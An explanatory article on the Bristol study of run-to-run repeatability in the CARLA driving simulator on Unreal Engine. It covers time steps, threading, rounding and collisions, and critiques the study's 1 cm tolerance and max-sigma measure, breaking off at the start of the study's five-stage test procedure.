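# The Bristol study of game-engine determinism in autonomous vehicle testing

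## What the study asked and how a game-engine simulator works

The Bristol study of game-engine determinism, from 2021 and 2022, tested whether a driving simulator built on a game engine gives the same result when someone runs the same test again. Many simulators for testing self-driving software run on game engines, the software that computes the physics of a video game's virtual world and draws it on the screen. In *On Determinism of Game Engines Used for Simulation-Based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2022) ran the tests on CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that uses Unreal Engine. Vehicle positions varied between runs of the same test, with a deviation of up to 59 cm. The deviation stayed under 1 cm only when the researchers kept the computer's load at or below about 75% of capacity and ignored everything after a collision.

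Greg Chance and Abanoub Ghobrial contributed equally to the paper. They worked with Kevin McAreavey and Kerstin Eder at the University of Bristol's Trustworthy Systems Laboratory, and with Séverin Lemaignan and Tony Pipe at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory of the University of the West of England. They posted a preprint under the same title on 7 April 2021, and *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems* published the final version online on 10 June 2022. After a small pilot in Unreal Engine alone, they took measurements only in CARLA on Unreal Engine, although the title refers to game engines in general. They drew on the documentation for Unity, another widely used engine, but did not test it.

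### Why testers want the same result twice

*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes simulation as the de facto way to test driving systems, because time, resources and the law limit physical tests. Some of the situations that matter most are also too dangerous to stage on the road. In a simulator, the tester controls the whole scene and can repeat a rare event, such as a pedestrian stepping out without looking, as often as necessary.

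The software under test drives one simulated car, the ego vehicle. Anything in the scene that can move or change is called an actor, including the ego vehicle, other cars and traffic signals. While the simulation runs, a program checks a set of assertions, which are rules such as staying in lane or keeping a minimum distance from pedestrians. The test fails if any of these rules is broken.

All of this works best if the same test has the same outcome every time. If a test fails on Monday and passes on Tuesday with no change to the code, the developer can't tell whether the car copes with that situation. Coverage figures, which track how much of the range of possible situations the tests have exercised, also become unstable, because a car and a pedestrian that meet in one run may miss each other in the next. Debugging suffers most directly, because developers normally find a bug by replaying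 the failure, changing something and replaying it again, which is hard when the failure doesn't recur. When Eck and colleagues surveyed software developers for *Understanding Flaky Tests* (2019), 77% said intermittent failures were time-consuming because they are difficult and sometimes impossible to reproduce.

Developers also re-run old tests after every code change to check whether it broke anything. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists this practice, called regression testing, among the methods for which deterministic simulation is crucial. Without determinism, a new failure could come from either the new code or the simulator.

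### Precision and accuracy

Chance and colleagues call a simulation deterministic if it always produces the same result from the same history of states and actions. The definition includes actions because the result should be able to change when, for example, a pedestrian takes a different route. The study is concerned with runs in which everyone does the same thing and the result still changes.

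The paper compares a simulator to a manufacturing process whose product is data. In a factory that cuts metal rods, no two rods are exactly the same length, so an inspector measures a batch, calculates the spread, and rejects any rod outside a set limit. The simulator's equivalent of a batch is a set of traces, which are logs of every actor's position at regular intervals during each run. The spread of those positions around their mean is the simulation variance. Lower variance means higher precision, so a deterministic simulator, which has zero variance, has perfect precision. The tolerance is the largest spread the tester will accept for a given purpose.

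Variance of position is measured in square metres, which few people can picture, so the paper reports its square root, the deviation, in metres. The authors loosely define tolerance as "permissible variance", but they set it at 1 cm, which is a length, and in practice compare the deviation with it.

Accuracy, unlike precision, describes how close the mean output comes to a reference value, which for a driving simulator is usually a real-world measurement. Suppose a real car travelling at 10 m/s needs 12.5 m to stop, on average. One simulator stops it in exactly 10 m on every run. That simulator is perfectly repeatable, but a developer who trusted it would approve a car that in reality hits a pedestrian standing 11 m away. Another simulator gives stopping distances of 12.3, 12.4, 12.5, 12.6 and 12.7 m over five runs. It is accurate because the mean is exactly right, but the deviation is about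 14 cm, far outside a 1 cm tolerance. The Bristol experiment measured only precision, so a simulator with an unrealistic model of the brakes could still pass it.

### The game loop

A game engine repeats a short cycle many times a second. The Bristol paper bases its diagram of this cycle on the simple version in Robert Nystrom's chapter *Game Loop* in *Game Programming Patterns*.

The loop starts each cycle by reading whatever input has arrived, without waiting for more. In a game, this input is key presses and the moves of computer-controlled characters. In a driving simulator, it is the steering, throttle and brake commands from the software under test and the next moves of the other actors.

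Next, the engine's physics calculation uses the position and speed of each object to work out where the object will be after a short interval, called the time step, or dt. Each calculation starts from the result of the one before. The engine may run several physics steps before it draws anything, because the calculations go wrong when the steps are long. According to *Synchrony and time-step* in the CARLA 0.9.9 documentation, the engine divides each step into at most six substeps of about 0.0167 s. A step of 0.05 s therefore becomes three substeps, and the physics cannot keep up with steps longer than 0.1 s.

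Then the engine draws the frame and returns to the input stage. Drawing matters because the ego vehicle's software has to recognise a pedestrian from the simulated cameras' images. The engine may draw between two physics updates, and the picture then lags slightly behind. With a dt of 0.05 s, a car moving at 10 m/s can appear up to half a metre behind its proper place. Some engines hide the lag by extrapolating the car's position, which can introduce errors. Chance and colleagues warn that both the lag and the extrapolation could affect tests of the software that interprets camera images.

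### How the time step can spoil a test

The real time needed to compute each frame varies with the complexity of the scene and whatever else the computer is doing. Engine designers have to decide how to set dt given this variation.

Games usually use a variable dt, where the engine measures how long the last frame took and advances the virtual world by the same amount. If the computer slows down, the steps get longer and the game keeps pace with real time. CARLA starts in this mode by default, and its *Configuring the simulation* states that simulations in this mode are not repeatable.

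For example, a car moving at 10 m/s brakes, losing 4 m/s of speed every second. The engine uses the simplest possible rule. It moves the car at its current speed for the whole time step, dt, and then updates the speed.

In the first run the computer is idle and produces two frames of 0.05 s each. The car moves 10 × 0.05 = 0.50 m and its speed falls to 9.8 m/s. It then moves 9.8 × 0.05 = 0.49 m and its speed falls to 9.6 m/s. After 0.1 s it has travelled 0.99 m.

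In the second run, a background program becomes active, and the engine completes only one 0.10 s frame in the same period. The car moves 10 × 0.10 = 1.00 m, and its speed falls to 9.6 m/s. It is 1 cm further along than in the first run, although the test, car and brakes are identical.

The exact answer is 0.98 m, so both runs are wrong, by different amounts. Updating the speed before the position gives 0.97 m and 0.96 m, so a single slow frame still causes a 1 cm difference, which is the entire Bristol tolerance.

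The difference between two runs can grow much larger once the driving software reacts to sensor data. If the software checks for pedestrians once per frame and starts braking one frame (0.05 s) later in the second run, the car stops half a metre further on, which may turn a near miss into a collision.

Real engines use more careful methods than this one, but their results still depend on dt. Fiedler's article *Fix Your Timestep!*, which the Bristol paper cites, describes effects ranging from a slightly different feel to fast objects passing through walls. A bug report on the public tracker of Epic Games, the maker of Unreal Engine, describes damping (the gradual loss of motion) affecting the same object differently at 25 and 60 frames per second.

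A semi-fixed dt caps the step size. With a cap of 0.05 s, the engine splits a frame of 0.07 s into a step of 0.05 s and a remainder of 0.02 s. This prevents the large errors but not the small ones. Fiedler considers it good enough in most cases and attributes the remaining differences to the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The braking car example suggests that they also arise because the remainders differ from run to run. If frames of 0.07 s and 0.03 s replace the two equal frames, the car takes steps of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.03 s and travels about 0.988 m instead of 0.99 m.

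With a fixed dt, every physics step has the same length, however long the frames take. The engine adds up the real time that has passed, runs as many whole steps as fit, and carries the remainder over to the next frame. After a frame of 0.07 s, it runs one step of 0.05 s and has 0.02 s left over. The next frame, of 0.03 s, brings the total back to 0.05 s, so the engine runs another step. The car travels 0.99 m, exactly as it did on the idle computer. Chance and colleagues' statement that a fixed step requires advance knowledge of the display's refresh rate is true only of the simplest kind of loop, which runs one physics step per drawn frame. Carrying leftover time forward, a method Fiedler describes in full, removes the requirement.

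### What games can tolerate

A fixed step has a drawback for players. If the computer needs more than 0.05 s to work out 0.05 s of physics, the game noticeably falls behind the clock, and trying to catch up adds to the work. With a variable step, the same game runs at the right speed on fast and slow machines, and players don't mind if a crate lands a centimetre to the left. According to course notes from the University of Nevada, Reno, games typically do not need exact physics because they are not real. Chance and colleagues add that some variation may even make a game more fun.

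Some game makers do need repeatability, though. Sanglard notes that constant time slices, which *StarCraft II* relies on, keep the machines in a multiplayer game in sync and make it simple to record and replay a match. So the industry already knows the technique, and the default settings reflect what most games need.

Unless a test includes real hardware, nobody is waiting at the controls, so it doesn't matter whether ten simulated seconds take two real seconds or two minutes. Testers can therefore give up real-time speed and use a fixed time step.

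### Deliberate and unintended variation

Some variation between runs is intentional, because real traffic is unpredictable and a tester may want the simulated drivers and pedestrians to behave differently each time. The simulator picks their behaviour with a random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed and always produces the same sequence from the same seed. The tester can change the seed to explore new situations or reuse an old one to repeat a particular run. In version 0.9.11, CARLA (2020) added the option to set a seed for the module that drives the background traffic. This option works only in synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for the test program's signal before each step.

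Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, separate this intentional nondeterminism from the unintentional kind, which comes from bugs or unpredictable components. A seed controls only the random number generator, so it does not help with variation that arises elsewhere. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes running the same simulation 30 times with artificial sensor noise and 30 times without it. The results still varied without the noise, partly because the simulator's separate programs did not wait for one another.

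Either kind of variation can produce a flaky test, one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails although neither the test nor the software under test has changed. How much the variation matters depends on how close the test comes to the line between passing and failing. In the five simulated stops from 12.3 to 12.7 m, the car never hits a pedestrian standing 20 m away, so the test passes every time. With the pedestrian at 12.55 m, the same five runs give three passes and two collisions.

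The Bristol researchers measured positions rather than test verdicts. They gave every actor a pre-set route and fixed the time step (dt) at 0.05 s, so the deviations they found were not caused by deliberate randomness or a variable time step.

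## Where repeatability can be lost and how to control it

With the routes and the time step fixed, any remaining variation must come from the computer, the operating system or the engine's own code. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance and colleagues reviewed possible sources of variation at each of these levels and tested several of them. Most of these sources can change which operations the computer carries out, or their order, from one run to the next.

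### Rounding

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. This rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds this to 100, adds the second 0.4 and ends up with 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

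Real computers keep about 16 digits in the common double-precision format, but the effect is the same. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6.

A computer that follows the IEEE standard for floating-point arithmetic, and adds the same numbers in the same order, makes the same rounding error every time. Rounding therefore reduces accuracy but not precision. Programmers often blame it when results change from run to run, which Chance and colleagues call a misconception.

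Results are repeatable only when the same compiled program runs on the same hardware, with the same configuration and order of execution. Changing a compiler setting or moving a calculation from the processor to the graphics card can rearrange the sums. A team that writes its tests on laptops and runs them on a server may see differences between the two, even if each machine's own results are repeatable. Using one build and one type of machine for all the runs in a comparison avoids this problem.

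Even on one machine, the order of calculations can change if parts of the engine work in parallel. Suppose three parts each calculate the force on a car from one point of contact, and the engine adds the forces as they arrive. The total may then differ in its last digit from run to run. This difference is too small to matter by itself, but the next physics step starts from the result, and a collision can magnify small differences in speed or angle.

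### Threads and scheduling

A thread is a sequence of instructions that can run alongside others in the same program. A computer usually has many more threads than processor cores, so the operating system's scheduler decides which thread runs on which core and for how long. These decisions depend on whatever else the computer is doing, such as installing an update, so they differ from run to run.

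A change in the order in which threads run does no harm if the threads are independent or the program makes them wait for each other. Otherwise there can be a race condition, in which the result depends on which thread runs first. For example, one thread moves a car from 10.0 m to 10.5 m along the road, and another checks whether the car has passed 10.2 m, the point at which a pedestrian should start walking. If the check runs after the move, the pedestrian starts at once. If it runs before, the pedestrian starts one step (0.05 s) later and, at a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, is 7 cm behind, which is seven times the Bristol tolerance.

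CARLA's traffic manager, the module that drives the background traffic, runs as a cycle of stages, each on a different thread, according to CARLA's documentation for Unreal Engine 5. According to the changelog for version 0.9.11, CARLA's developers made the module's deterministic option work by sorting vehicles by ID and avoiding race conditions. Sorting makes the module handle vehicles in the same order on every run.

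The Bristol study is inconsistent about how much scheduling matters. Its summary of causes says that basic thread scheduling should not affect determinism unless someone changes the scheduling policy, operating system or machine, but that an unexpected new thread could take up time and reduce the number of physics updates in a pass through the game loop. In its recommendations, however, the study suggests that scheduling may be a major contributor to its results.

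An engine running in real time could plausibly lose updates when the computer is busy. In CARLA's synchronous mode with a fixed time step, the computer should still complete the same updates, only later. If scheduling affects repeatability in this mode, it more likely does so by changing the order of the work.

The researchers had seen more variation on a heavily loaded computer, so they tested whether competition for processor time was the cause. They used NICE, a Linux program that sets a process's priority on a scale from −20 (highest) to +19 (lowest), with 0 as the default. They ran 1,000 repeats of Test 1, in which two cars meet at a T-junction without colliding, and compared three priority settings, with no added load and with 75% added load on the processor and graphics card.

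Lowering the simulator's priority below the default made little difference. Raising it significantly reduced the variance under the 75% load, but a gap remained between the loaded and unloaded results. The authors suggest that this may be because NICE does not fully control scheduling. It influences how much processor time the simulator gets, but it doesn't fix the order in which the simulator's threads run or affect the graphics card, which carried part of the artificial load.

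The trial is good evidence that competition for processor time causes some of the variation, since the researchers changed only the priority. It doesn't show which operations inside the simulator changed. Chance and colleagues recommend closing every program the simulation doesn't need and raising the simulator's priority, with NICE on Linux or the equivalent task setting on Windows.

A more thorough but slower remedy is to run all of a program's threads on a single core, so that no two can use the same memory at the same moment, and to control when one thread gives way to another. The debugger rr, which originated at Mozilla, does this to record a failing run and replay it exactly. The Bristol study describes a driving simulator with this level of control as an ambitious goal for future work.

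### Memory access times

On many multi-core computers, a core can reach its own memory faster than memory that belongs to another core. Engineers call this non-uniform memory access (NUMA). If the operating system places the simulator on different cores in different runs, the same calculation may take slightly more or less time. This difference in timing can change the result only if it lets one task overtake another.

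The researchers used a program called numactl to pin the simulator and the test script to single cores, which reduced simulation variance by 2%. Because deviation is the square root of variance, the deviation fell by only about 1%, equivalent to a drop from 1 cm to 0.99 cm. The team left numactl out of its later tests and recommends it mainly for simulators that are already close to the tolerance. They tested on a single-processor desktop and expect access times to matter more on high-performance systems.

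Pinning a simulator to one core, like running it under rr, stops its threads from running at the same time. But the operating system still decides when to switch between them, so their order can vary. The small improvement from pinning is therefore evidence against simultaneous execution as the main cause, but not against thread order.

### Memory errors

Faulty hardware, electromagnetic interference or a cosmic ray can flip a single bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back. The effect depends on which bit flips. If the engine stores a car's position as 12.5 m in the 32-bit format, flipping the last bit moves the car by about a thousandth of a millimetre, while flipping the lowest bit of the exponent puts it at 25 m.

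Such errors occur at random, so they can make identical runs differ. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that let the computer detect and repair a single flipped bit. Commercial simulation facilities use it as standard, but the Bristol machine had 64 GB of non-ECC memory. Before the experiment, the researchers screened the main memory with the full memtest86 suite and the graphics memory with the 11 tests in cuda_memtest, and found no failures.

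Screening finds defective memory but can't rule out a stray bit flip during a later run. According to the Bristol study, such errors are likely to be rare unless there is strong background radiation or the simulations run for thousands of hours. The study also describes thousands of hours as typical in autonomous vehicle verification, so ECC memory is a sensible precaution for a full test programme.

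### How pedestrians choose a path

CARLA's pedestrians find their way with A* ("A star"), a standard search algorithm, using a navigation mesh, which is a map of the ground where they can walk. A* keeps a list, called the frontier, of places to explore next. In the usual version, it ranks them by the length of the route so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. It repeatedly takes the place with the lowest total and adds the neighbouring places to the list until it reaches the destination.

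Two places can have the same total. Suppose a pedestrian wants to reach a point 5 m away on the other side of a thin barrier. Each end of the barrier is 3 m from the pedestrian and 4 m from the destination, so both ends have a total of 7 m and A* has to pick one. Both routes are exactly 7 m long, so A* won't find a shorter one through the other end. But the ends are 4.8 m apart, so a car that hits the pedestrian on one route may miss on the other.

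The choice depends on how the frontier breaks ties. A stable queue takes tied entries in order of arrival, so if A* always adds the left end first, the queue always picks the left end.

The most common design, a binary heap, is faster but unstable, meaning it doesn't always remove tied entries in the order they arrived. It may take the right end first even though the left arrived earlier. But the same sequence of additions and removals always produces the same internal arrangement, so the pedestrian would go right on every run. A queue that breaks ties at random can send the pedestrian left on one run and right on the next.

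Chance and colleagues infer from Unreal's documentation and source code that CARLA uses a binary heap, and they conclude that its path-finding should be deterministic as long as the heap is always built in the same way. However, they write in their summary of causes that any implementation of A* must use a stable queue to ensure deterministic results. This requirement is too strict by their own analysis, because an unstable queue is enough if it is deterministic.

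A stable queue also doesn't stop a change outside the simulator from altering the order in which A* adds places to the frontier, which is the problem that worries the Bristol researchers. If the right end starts being added first, a stable queue will switch to it. The researchers say the advantage of a stable queue is that programmers may find such a change easier to detect.

The main experiment hardly tested any of this, because the researchers gave the pedestrians waypoints every 10 cm, which left A* almost no choice of route. Their paths were almost perfectly repeatable, but that is weak evidence about pedestrians who choose their own way across a street. For pedestrians like these, the researchers recommend a fixed navigation mesh and fixed random seeds.

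### Engine settings

Besides the mesh and the seeds, Chance and colleagues recommend a fixed time step, such as 0.05 s in CARLA or Unity's default of 0.02 s. CARLA should run in synchronous mode so that data don't reach the simulator out of order. Anyone testing camera software needs to control the weather, lighting, reflections and how fast the engine loads surface textures.

The authors also advise testers to keep the same versions of CARLA and Unreal throughout, because their earlier trials showed that the version affects the results. Upgrading can, for example, change the number of physics substeps. CARLA 0.9.9 divides a step of 0.05 s into three, whereas the default maximum of 0.01 s per substep in later documentation divides it into five. A tester who upgrades without changing the test script may therefore get a different path for the same car.

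In a preliminary study with a pedestrian and a moving block, the Bristol team tested whether Unreal's own options would improve repeatability. The team tried the Enable Enhanced Determinism setting, a command-line option named "deterministic" and strict floating-point arithmetic. It also changed the physics substeps, turned off the graphics and ran the test as a packaged program. None of these changes significantly reduced the variance compared with the default settings, and the team went back to the defaults.

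The result for strict arithmetic fits the study's argument that rounding alone does not make runs differ. But the trial included no cars, so it does not show whether any of the options would help with the more complicated physics of wheels and suspension.

The software under test can also add variation, especially if it includes machine learning. The Bristol study included no such software and recommends treating it as a separate source of variation. A team can first measure the simulator's variation with hard-coded routes, then connect the driving software and measure again.

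### What CARLA now requires

The Bristol experiment used CARLA 0.9.6 on Unreal Engine 4.22, and CARLA's developers have since changed several parts that affect repeatability. In version 0.9.11, they replaced Unreal's partly random animation of pedestrians hit by cars with CARLA's own, which is less realistic but deterministic by default.

The next version came out in August 2021, between the Bristol preprint and the journal article. Writing on the project's website, corkyw10 (2021), in *CARLA 0.9.12 Release*, announced that collisions were now "fully deterministic when certain conditions are met". The announcement gives no measurements. CARLA's later documentation for the 0.9 series sets out the conditions:

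- The simulation must use synchronous mode and a fixed time step.
- Synchronous mode must be on before the world loads or reloads. Otherwise the runs can start with different timestamps, which causes small differences in the physics and the traffic lights.
- The tester must reload the world before each repetition.
- The test program should send its commands in batches, because an overloaded server occasionally loses a command sent on its own. With a batch, the server either carries out each command or reports a failure.

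If the test includes background traffic, the traffic manager needs its own synchronous setting and a fixed seed, as in CARLA's *Traffic manager* tutorial.

The Bristol paper reports using synchronous mode and a fixed step but doesn't mention reloading the world or batching commands. Batching is relevant to the extra variation under load because commands sent without it can be lost. In the experiment, a program kept correcting the cars' course as they followed their waypoints, and a lost correction would have sent a car slightly off its path. Such losses are rare according to CARLA's documentation, so this is only a possible explanation, but a team repeating the experiment could easily test it by running the scenarios with and without batching.

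A larger change came with the move to Unreal Engine 5. *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024) announced the new engine in December 2024 and listed many features that were missing, unfinished or untested, but it doesn't discuss determinism. According to CARLA's *Release 0.10.0* notes, the developers also replaced PhysX, which had calculated the physics, with a different system called Chaos.

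The developers expected the old and new lines of CARLA to coexist, and in September 2025 *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) presented another version on Unreal Engine 4.26. CARLA 1.0 followed in 2026 and runs on Unreal Engine 5.8, according to CARLA's current documentation. TIER IV (2026), the company behind the open-source driving software Autoware, announced in November that it had contributed to CARLA 1.0.

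The 2021 announcement about collisions applied to PhysX, so it may not hold for Chaos. A fixed time step, synchronous mode and fixed seeds are still sensible precautions, but a team that moves to Chaos needs to measure the variance again, including after collisions.

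## The CARLA experiment and what it measured

The main experiment in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* used a simulated T-junction from a project on urban transport. The researchers designed six scenarios for the junction, ran each 1,000 times, and compared the actors' positions across the runs.

### Six scenarios

In Tests 1 and 2, two cars meet at the junction, and they collide only in Test 2. Tests 3 and 4 add a pedestrian who crosses the road, and in Test 4 one of the cars hits the pedestrian. Tests 5 and 6 involve only pedestrians, who bump into each other in Test 6. The researchers included collisions because they had found high variance in earlier Unreal Engine trials when actors hit solid objects.

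The map measured 354 m by 170 m. Cars travelled up to 70 m and pedestrians up to 25 m, in runs of 10 to 20 simulated seconds. Both had waypoints every 10 cm, and the cars followed theirs with a PID controller. This common feedback method bases each correction on how large the error is, how much it has built up and how fast it is changing.

The experiment had no self-driving software in control, so nothing in the scene could notice another actor and react. It therefore can't show how far positions would vary in a full test. A controller on a fixed route keeps steering the car back towards the same line, whereas driving software may respond to a small difference by braking earlier or choosing another lane.

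The team ran CARLA 0.9.6 on a desktop computer with an Intel i9-9960X processor and an Nvidia RTX 2080 graphics card. Each physics step was 0.05 s, and they logged each actor's position every two steps, or 0.1 s. A 10-second run therefore produced about 100 positions per actor.

To imitate the demands of a larger simulation, the researchers ran other programs that only used up processor and graphics capacity. They varied this load from 0 to 95% and describe the percentages as approximate.

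### The tolerance and the formula

Chance and colleagues chose a tolerance of 1 cm by ruling out two extremes. With a tolerance of 1 m, a tester couldn't distinguish a collision from a near miss. With a tolerance of 10⁻¹² m, tiny computational differences would make a good simulator fail.

5 mm or 3 cm would also avoid both problems, so this argument doesn't justify 1 cm in particular. The researchers say that the right value also depends on vehicle speed, and that a team may have to find it by experiment. For scale, a car moving at 10 m/s covers 1 cm in a thousandth of a second.

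To compare a result with the tolerance, the team reduced all the logs for a scenario to one number, max σ. For actor a at time t, the variance across n runs is

σₐ²(t) = (1/n) × the sum of (position in each run − mean position)²

The team calculated this for every actor at every logged moment, took the largest value and then its square root:

max σ = √(largest σₐ²(t) over all a and t)

Suppose that, three seconds into a test, a car has travelled 20.00 m in four runs and 20.05 m in a fifth. The mean is 20.01 m, so four runs differ from it by 1 cm and one by 4 cm. The squares of these differences add up to 4 × 1 + 16 = 20 cm². Dividing by five gives a variance of 4 cm², so σ is 2 cm. If no actor has a larger σ at any moment, max σ for the whole test is 2 cm, which exceeds the tolerance.

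### The results

Chance and colleagues report each result twice. The unrestricted figure covers every run in full, at every load. The restricted figure excludes all runs above 75% load and, in the remaining runs, everything after a collision.

| Test | Actors | Collision | Max σ, unrestricted | Max σ, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two cars | None | 3 cm | 0.70 cm |
| 2 | Two cars | Car and car | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
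| 3 | Two cars and a pedestrian | None | 7 cm | 0.052 cm |
| 4 | Two cars and a pedestrian | Car and pedestrian | 59 cm | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² m |
| 5 | Pedestrians only | None | 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ m | 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ m |
| 6 | Pedestrians only | Pedestrian and pedestrian | 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ m | 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ m |

Without restrictions, every scenario with a car in it exceeded the tolerance. The 59 cm in Test 4 is a standard deviation, not the largest error, so the car must have been 59 cm or more from its mean position in at least one run. This happened even though the controller was meant to keep the car on its route.

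The smallest values in the table are a hundredth of the width of an atom or less. Unreal Engine 4 stores positions as 32-bit numbers. At 12.5 m, the smallest step between these numbers is about a thousandth of a millimetre, which is too coarse to record such small differences. The positions were most likely identical in every run, and the tiny values are rounding error from the variance calculation. The authors warn that some software libraries calculate variance incorrectly if the user chooses the wrong precision.

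Test 4 has a much smaller restricted figure than Test 3, although both have two cars and a pedestrian. One possible reason is that the restricted data for Test 4 stop at the collision, about six seconds in, while those for Test 3 continue to the end of the run. Variation that builds up late in a run would affect only Test 3's figure. The restricted column is therefore a poor guide to which scenario is most repeatable.

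### What happened after a collision

The researchers plotted max σ over time for the two scenarios in which a car hits something. In Test 2, at 25% load, the deviation stayed within the tolerance until the cars collided and then rose above it. Test 4 showed the same pattern. Since the load was low, the collision alone was enough to push the deviation above the tolerance.

In Test 4, the car that hit the pedestrian diverged immediately. The pedestrian's deviation stayed very small throughout, but CARLA removes a pedestrian from the scene after such a collision, so the pedestrian's position could not vary afterwards. The second car was not involved in the collision, but its position also began to vary widely between runs about five seconds later.

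The paper doesn't explain how the variation reached the second car. That car had a fixed route and no driving software, so it couldn't have braked or swerved in response to the accident. The first car may have touched it after going off course, or the engine may handle the vehicles' physics together, so that a change in one car's calculations changes the order in which the other's are done. Repeating Test 4 with the second car on a distant road would help to separate these explanations, because the cars couldn't touch.

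Chance and colleagues conclude that any collision could affect every actor in the simulation. One car in one scenario shows that effects can spread this way, but not how often they do. Their statement that all results after a collision will exceed the tolerance is too broad. It holds for the collisions they tested that involved a car, but the pedestrians in Test 6 collided without measurable effect.

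The Bristol researchers advise testers to consider stopping a test when a collision occurs. If testers only want to know whether the car avoids a crash, they lose nothing by stopping there, because the car has already failed. A developer can still replay the moments before the impact to look for the cause. But testers who want to know how badly the car was damaged, or whether it went on to hit someone else, need the test to continue after the collision.

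### The effect of load

Tests 1 and 3, which have cars but no collisions, exceeded the 1 cm tolerance only at loads above 75%. Over the whole run, Tests 2 and 4 exceeded it at every load, but at loads up to about 75% they stayed within it until the collision. The pedestrian-only tests stayed within it at every load.

The authors therefore recommend keeping the load at or below 75%, or below 50% for a team that needs more precision. It is not entirely clear whether the 75% is the total load. The authors describe it as the utilisation of the system, which suggests a total, but the scale starts at 0% and a computer running CARLA is never idle, so the percentages may describe only the added load. If so, the total load at the 75% setting was higher than 75%. A team can allow for this by treating 75% as the limit for everything running on the machine, including the simulator.

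### Why 1,000 runs

In the laboratory's early trials, the simulator was almost perfectly repeatable, with rare large errors. Of 1,000 runs, 997 agreed to within about 10⁻¹³ cm, and the other three strayed by about 10 cm or more.

A small sample can easily miss errors like these. If each run independently has a 0.3% chance of deviating, the chance that none of 100 runs deviates is 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 74%. With 1,000 runs, the chance of missing the problem falls to about 5%.

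The 0.3% is uncertain because it comes from only three events. The true rate could plausibly be from about 0.6 to 9 in 1,000, and at the lower end 1,000 runs would miss the problem more than half the time. An error that occurs once in 10,000 runs would go undetected in 1,000 runs about 90% of the time. Even after 1,000 clean runs, a simulator could therefore still deviate, though probably in fewer than about three runs per thousand.

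Chance and colleagues advise testers to increase the number of runs tenfold at a time, watching max σ, until they are confident that it will stay within the tolerance. They prefer the maximum to an average because they consider it critical to detect even a single run outside the tolerance.

### What max σ can miss

Their formula takes the maximum σ over actors and moments, so one bad moment can't be averaged away by good ones. But σ at each moment is a kind of average over runs, so it can stay low even when one run among many is bad.

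Suppose, in an example based on the early trials, that 997 runs put a car at exactly the same point and three put it 10 cm further on. The mean moves by 0.03 cm, so the three stray runs are 9.97 cm from it and the rest are 0.03 cm from it. The variance is (3 × 9.97² + 997 × 0.03²) / 1,000, or about 0.30 cm², which makes σ about 0.55 cm. If this is the worst moment in the test, the simulator is well within the 1 cm limit.

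If one run in 1,000 strays by 30 cm, σ is about 0.95 cm, which also passes. A 30 cm error could easily turn a near miss into a collision, and the authors want to detect such errors.

A larger sample is more likely to contain a rare error, but each error has less effect on σ. To push σ above 1 cm, a single stray run has to be off by about 3.3 cm in a set of 10 runs, 10 cm in 100, 32 cm in 1,000 and 1 metre in 10,000. If 0.3% of runs stray by 10 cm, σ settles at around 0.55 cm however many runs the team adds, so following the advice to keep increasing the sample would end in a pass.

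These calculations follow from the published formula, but the paper's wording could be read another way. It describes the early trials in terms of each run's deviation. If the team took the largest of those deviations, the result would reflect nearly the full deviation of a single bad run. The researchers published their scripts and a setup guide on GitHub, and anyone who reuses the scripts should check which calculation they perform.

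A simple addition would be the range, the greatest distance between any two runs for the same actor at the same moment. The three 10 cm errors would give a range of 10 cm and the single 30 cm error would give 30 cm, so both cases would fail. Adding more runs cannot reduce the range.

The range also has weaknesses, because it depends only on the highest and lowest values. One corrupted log can make a good simulator fail, and an error that happens once can produce the same range as one that happens in half the runs. The range also tends to grow with the number of runs, so a fair comparison needs the same number from each simulator. Reporting σ, the range and the number of runs outside the tolerance together would avoid most of these problems.

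For the restricted results, the paper gives the tolerance as ±1 cm, but a max σ of 0.98 cm doesn't mean that every run stayed within 1 cm of the mean. If positions along the road in Test 2 followed a bell curve when σ peaked, about 31% of runs would be outside that limit. The same 0.98 cm could also come from 999 identical runs and one that was 31 cm away. A developer would treat these two cases very differently, but couldn't tell them apart from max σ alone.

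### How much margin the limits leave

The restricted result for Test 2 is only 0.02 cm below the 1 cm tolerance. Even under the favourable assumption of a bell curve, an estimate of σ from 1,000 runs has a standard error of about 2.2%, or about 0.02 cm. Another 1,000 runs on the same computer could therefore exceed the tolerance by chance. The paper also doesn't specify how it combines an actor's three coordinates into one variance, and that choice alone could move the result above the tolerance.

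The researchers found the two restrictions by looking at where the deviation exceeded 1 cm. They then removed the data beyond those points and reported that the rest was within 1 cm. This is a reasonable way to find a working limit, but the 0.98 cm figure isn't an independent test of that limit. It would be a stronger test to set the restrictions first and then apply them to new runs, preferably at a different junction.

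The collision rule also can't help unless runs agree until the collision. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran CARLA 0.9.15 with driving software in control and found that the sensor data usually differed within the first three time steps. They counted any difference, however small, so the cars' positions may still have been within 1 cm of each other between runs at that point.

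Chance and colleagues warn that their figures are specific to their hardware and software and may not transfer directly to other systems. A team with a different graphics card or a newer version of CARLA might find a limit of 40% load, or 90%. The authors therefore offer a general procedure that teams can use to measure the limits of their own systems.

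## What the findings mean for safety evidence

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* describes a general procedure with five stages. The tester changes one possible cause of variation at a time and keeps everything else constant.

1. Experimental design: choose every type of actor the real tests will use, give each a hard-coded path, include runs with and without collisions, and set a tolerance.
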